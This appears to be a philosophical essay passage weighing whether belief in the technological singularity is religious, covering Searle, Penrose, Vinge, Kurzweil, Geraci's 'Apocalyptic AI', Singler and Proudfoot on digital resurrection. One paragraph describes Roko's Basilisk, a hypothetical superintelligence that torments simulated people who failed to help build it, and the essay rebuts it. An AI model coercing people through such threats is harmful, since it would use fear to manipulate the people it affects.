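An intelligence explosion could happen even if Díez Faixat is right that no machine will ever be conscious. If two machines gave the same output in every situation but only one was conscious, they would still write the same code and build the same successors at the same speed. If one set off an intelligence explosion, the other would too.

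Vinge blurred this point. He wrote of computers that are "awake", and he thought the singularity might never come if the critiques of machine minds by the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose were valid, although the two critiques have quite different consequences.

Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, but he assumed that the program could give good answers. If the people outside asked for a better computer chip and the rule book were good enough, the man would pass out a working design, whether or not anything in the room understood it. Searle's conclusion could therefore be correct without slowing Good's loop.

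Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no algorithm could establish. Such a limit on what machines can do could stop an intelligence explosion if AI research depended on that kind of insight. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. This does not refute Penrose's argument, which concerns what algorithms can do in principle, but whatever he thinks machines lack has not prevented them from doing research mathematics.

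A critic could still argue that some necessary ability depends on feeling. Nikola Danaylov, a podcaster who has interviewed hundreds of people about the singularity, comes close to this in *NOT Logic, BIOLogic* (2026). He thinks machines get their whole sense of what matters from living beings. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose screens showed five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds, and correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

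Petrov's judgement was excellent, but his reasoning is easy to state, and a machine that had learned what a first strike looks like could apply it. The broader point may still be right. If AI could never choose a worthwhile research question without human help, the self-improvement loop would still be limited by how fast people work. That limit on performance would appear in data on AI research, and showing that machines have no feelings would not establish it.

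Díez Faixat connects feeling with performance in another way. Like Wilber, he holds that every outer change in things requires a matching inner change, and he concludes that a purely technological singularity is impossible. Yet he also says that robots can imitate logical thought without the slightest hint of consciousness. AI's abilities have grown enormously in the last few years. Either AI systems have undergone a matching inner change, in which case he is wrong about machines, or his principle does not hold for them.

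Conversely, if AI research took off in 2027 and superintelligence followed, that would not be evidence of a spiritual awakening. Good's argument gives us the same reason to expect superintelligence whether or not evolution is heading for an Omega Point or a final Singularity, so it is equally likely with or without an awakening.

Machines that spoke of awakening would do little to change this. In 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of its Claude Opus 4 model talked freely to each other, most of the conversations reached themes such as cosmic unity within thirty turns. The model had learned from human writing that includes a good deal of mysticism, so it could produce such language without any experience behind it. It could also be describing real experiences in borrowed words, and the transcripts alone do not settle which is true.

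Teilhard's law says that consciousness rises with complexity, which would make an intelligence explosion look more significant. But this reading assumes the law is true, which the explosion was supposed to prove. Steinhart's repaired version of the law replaces consciousness with computation. An explosion would support that version, but it wouldn't show whether anything had become more aware.

### Unpredictable and ineffable

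Vinge and the spiritual writers both place the end beyond ordinary understanding, but Vinge means that it is unpredictable, while the spiritual writers mean that it is ineffable, which is to say that words cannot convey it. Something can be unpredictable without being ineffable. Nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers, for example, but anyone will be able to read them out after the draw. The taste of pineapple is predictable but ineffable, since someone who has never eaten one can confidently predict that tomorrow's pineapple will taste as pineapples do, but no description will tell them what that is like.

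Vinge's claim is about prediction. He called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded", and to describe the weeks after it he had "only analogies to point to", mainly the rise of humankind among the other animals. He did not claim that those living in the new world would be unable to describe it.

Díez Faixat describes the end at length. In his account, when the pure witness of the last stage falls away, so does the distinction between observer and world, leaving an open, joyful reality that was there all along. He says people will learn this "experientially" and speaks of "the unique and ineffable Self". He claims to know what will happen, in what order and in which year, but he cannot put into words what it will be like.

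Ineffability therefore shields only part of his account from criticism. An outsider is poorly placed to correct a meditator's report of an experience that words cannot convey. But the claim that everyone will be able to have this experience in 2217 is an ordinary prediction, and people can judge it by the same standards as any other predicted date.

The obstacles also have different remedies. People can reduce unpredictability by gathering evidence, building better models or waiting, but none of this would tell someone who has never eaten pineapple what it tastes like. The spiritual writers recommend practice, and they say that some people have already reached at least part of the goal. On Vinge's account, nobody has yet been past the singularity, so nobody can describe it from experience.

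The accounts differ most over foresight. As Díez Faixat summarises Aurobindo, supermind sees past, present and future at once, and it "knows all things in itself and as itself," so someone who reached it would have nothing left to predict. Vinge expected that people who remain ordinary humans would become less able to see ahead once greater minds arrived.

Vinge's comparison of people to a flatworm faced with opera describes a limit set by brain size, though it resembles ineffability. The flatworm cannot understand opera because its nervous system is too small, whereas people have larger ones and can discuss it. Contemplatives generally do not think that a larger brain would bring anyone closer to enlightenment, and many warn that cleverness gets in the way.

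Vinge ended his 1993 essay by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of God as "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension." By this definition, a mind could be God to people but an ordinary colleague to equally capable minds. Teilhard's Omega, by contrast, is God for everyone and existed before any other mind.

### Apocalyptic AI

The best-known accusation that belief in the singularity is religious is the joke that it is "the Rapture for geeks". First Things' *Singularity Watch* quotes the phrase from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Many American evangelicals expect the Rapture, when Christ will lift believers out of the world and into heaven. The novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later used *The Rapture of the Nerds* as a title.

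The joke comparing the singularity to the Rapture combines ideas from two authors who disagree. The Rapture is sudden, like the runaway growth of intelligence that Vinge described, and nearly everyone vanishes in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*. But Vinge was far from sure that the singularity would be good for people. Kurzweil is sure it will be, but he expects humans to merge with machines gradually, over decades.

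Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, turned the comparison into a detailed argument. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. The writers felt alienated from the world, hoped for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same elements in popular books about AI, mainly those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, sets out the parallels more fully:

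| Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and certain to die |
| God will soon establish a new kingdom | Evolution will soon produce a world of intelligent machines and virtual reality |
| The saved receive glorified bodies | People copy their minds into machines |
| The dead rise | Future computers simulate the dead |
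| God has planned it all | Technological progress makes it inevitable |

The parallels are close, and Kurzweil supplies some of them himself by writing that people need a new religion. But the table leaves out God's judgement of the dead and condemnation of the wicked, which give Revelation much of its force. Kurzweil's future has no such judgement and no hell. The second row also fits Moravec better than Kurzweil, whose main route to the singularity adds to the brain instead of abandoning it.

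Geraci also gathered evidence that these ideas had spread. In a survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books. *IEEE Spectrum*, with a circulation above 385,000, published a special report on the singularity in 2008, although most of the contributors were sceptical. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, and the final text included concerns about hyperintelligent machines. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found, opened on a NASA campus with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places on its graduate programme.

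This is good evidence of influence, but influence does not establish a religious origin. People might read Kurzweil because they like his hopes or because they find his graphs convincing. Many roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci that they had never discussed the claims before he visited.

Geraci's comparison with Japan addresses the role of religion more directly. In Shinto, objects as well as living things can have spiritual power, and Japanese factories often had Shinto priests perform rituals when early industrial robots arrived. Geraci suggests that this background made it easier for the Japanese to welcome robots as they are, whereas the American writers wanted machines to free them from their bodies. Two countries are too few to prove that religion caused the difference, and Geraci asks for more research on others, such as India.

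Kurzweil's idea of immortality is also closer to some religious traditions than to others. According to an essay in The Kenyon Review, he promises to preserve the individual mind, as Judaism, Christianity and Islam do, while Hinduism and Buddhism treat personality as transient. Teilhard likewise insisted that persons survive at Omega, but Díez Faixat thinks there were never any separate persons to preserve.

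### Gods, devils and copies of the dead

In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, Beth Singler of the University of Zurich uses the term "epistemic osmosis" for the way religious ideas reach people who reject religion. People who speculate about the purpose of life or the end of history fall back on the stories around them, which in the West are mostly Protestant. Singler adds that futurists tend to use a simplified God, defined as all-knowing and all-powerful. A machine that keeps getting more capable fits that description easily, but it would fit a particular goddess such as Durga much less well, because she has a character of her own.

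The idea of hell also appears in technological accounts. In 2010 Roko, a user of the internet forum LessWrong, suggested that a future superintelligence might torment simulated copies of people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Singler mentions this thought experiment, known as Roko's Basilisk, as an example of AI as eternal tormentor. It resembles a sermon on damnation, but a better objection is that the machine would have no motive to carry out the threat. Once it existed, tormenting anyone would use computing power and could not make it arrive any sooner.

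Singler describes her method as agnostic, meaning she studies such beliefs without judging whether they are true. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a chapter in a volume she edited with Fraser Watts, is less neutral. It calls AI a millenarian project, like the movements that have expected Christ's return in times of stress, because human-level AI always seems to lie in the future. It answers the question of whether AI will save or destroy us with "Probably neither". The comparison is already dated, since many researchers now expect, partly on the basis of measurements, that AI will match the best human experts within a few years.

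In 2012 the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined the belief that future machines will bring people back from the dead as software, which she called technological supernaturalism. Kurzweil hopes to re-create his dead father in a similar way. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he argues that the re-creation would be more like his father than his father would be if he were still alive.

This could be true in one sense, because people change. A replica based on records of a man at fifty might resemble him at that age more closely than he himself would at ninety. But the man at ninety would still be the father, while the replica might only be like him.

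Proudfoot's main difficulty concerns copies. Suppose a machine makes two identical copies of a dead woman, Anna, and one lives in Paris and the other in Tokyo. If each of them is Anna, they are the same person, yet they have different jobs and friends. It seems arbitrary to say that only the one in Paris is Anna. If neither is, then a single copy would not have been Anna either, because whether someone in Paris is Anna can hardly depend on whether there is another copy in Tokyo.

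One reply, which draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that a copy need not be the same person, because having a copy is about as good as surviving. That may comfort some people, but it is less than the resurrection Kurzweil's readers might have hoped for. Proudfoot also doubts that superintelligent machines would want to revive anyone. Assuming that they would love us, as Tipler does in his Omega Point theory, means treating them as human.

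She explains the belief's appeal partly through terror management theory, the psychological theory that people cling to ideas that protect them from the fear of death. She accepts that this explanation does not disprove the singularity hypothesis, any more than it would disprove a religion.

### What the resemblance proves

Danaylov, who accuses Kurzweil's account of being religious, once believed it himself. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* changed his life in 2006. In Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story*, a July 2026 interview with the philosopher Cadell Last, Danaylov calls Kurzweil brilliant and humble but says Kurzweil's six epochs are "creationist in character" because they put human beings back at the centre of the universe, as the species through which matter wakes up. He also objects that they reduce many possible futures to one and promise immortality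 and abundance, as religions promise heaven.

The word "creationist" is unfair to Kurzweil in one respect. He accepts evolution, and he inferred that humanity is probably the most advanced civilization because nobody has noticed any others. That inference may be wrong, but it is based on an observation. Danaylov has a stronger case against the single line of progress, which is open to the same objection that Medawar made to Teilhard.

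In his August essay, Danaylov concedes that the price of computing has fallen for decades, and that "two claims can share a shape without sharing a fate." This is the main reply to the charge. Climate scientists also warn of a coming catastrophe, blame human conduct and call for people to change their ways. Their forecasts rest on measurements of the atmosphere, so a resemblance to prophecy is no reason to reject them. Good's argument likewise depends on whether machines can improve machines fast enough, and no fact about the Book of Revelation bears on that.

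The resemblance between the two accounts can still be a reason for caution. If people believe in the singularity because they fear death, their number and confidence are weak grounds for expecting it, and we should look harder at their evidence. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that compares evangelicals, climate scientists and AI researchers, raises a similar concern about pessimists. It suggests that religious stories may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overestimate the danger of AI relative to climate change. Showing that he did would require finding a mistake in his reasoning.

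How people respond to failed predictions is also more informative than their vocabulary. McKenna's end date passed without incident, and a forecaster who keeps setting new dates is hard to take seriously. Kurzweil has kept to his date for human-level AI, and he may be right. He has been less strict about the merger, since he has postponed the nanobots but not the singularity that depends on them.

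Danaylov worries most about the belief that the singularity is inevitable. He compares it with the Marxism he grew up with in Bulgaria, where the future was official doctrine and anyone who resisted it was an obstacle. He argues that this belief excuses people from responsibility even if the prediction comes true. An engineer who thinks superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does has less reason to ask whether to build it. This criticism applies to Vinge as well as Kurzweil.

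The charge that Kurzweil's theory is religious therefore fits some parts of it much better than others. It hardly applies to his figures for the price of computing, which anyone can check. It fits his predicted merger of people and machines somewhat better. The Human Life Review accepts that computers are getting faster but finds no evidence that such a merger is possible. That is too strong, because paralysed people have already controlled computers through implants in their brains. But moving a cursor is far from adding new layers to the neocortex, and the prediction that implants will progress from one to the other rests largely on hope.

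The comparison with religion fits best where Kurzweil has no trend to extrapolate. He cannot learn from the price of chips whether a simulation of his father would be his father, or whether a universe full of computers would be conscious. In Danaylov's words, "The theology begins where the graph ends." Geraci credits writers such as Kurzweil with intellectual honesty because they make their spiritual claims openly.
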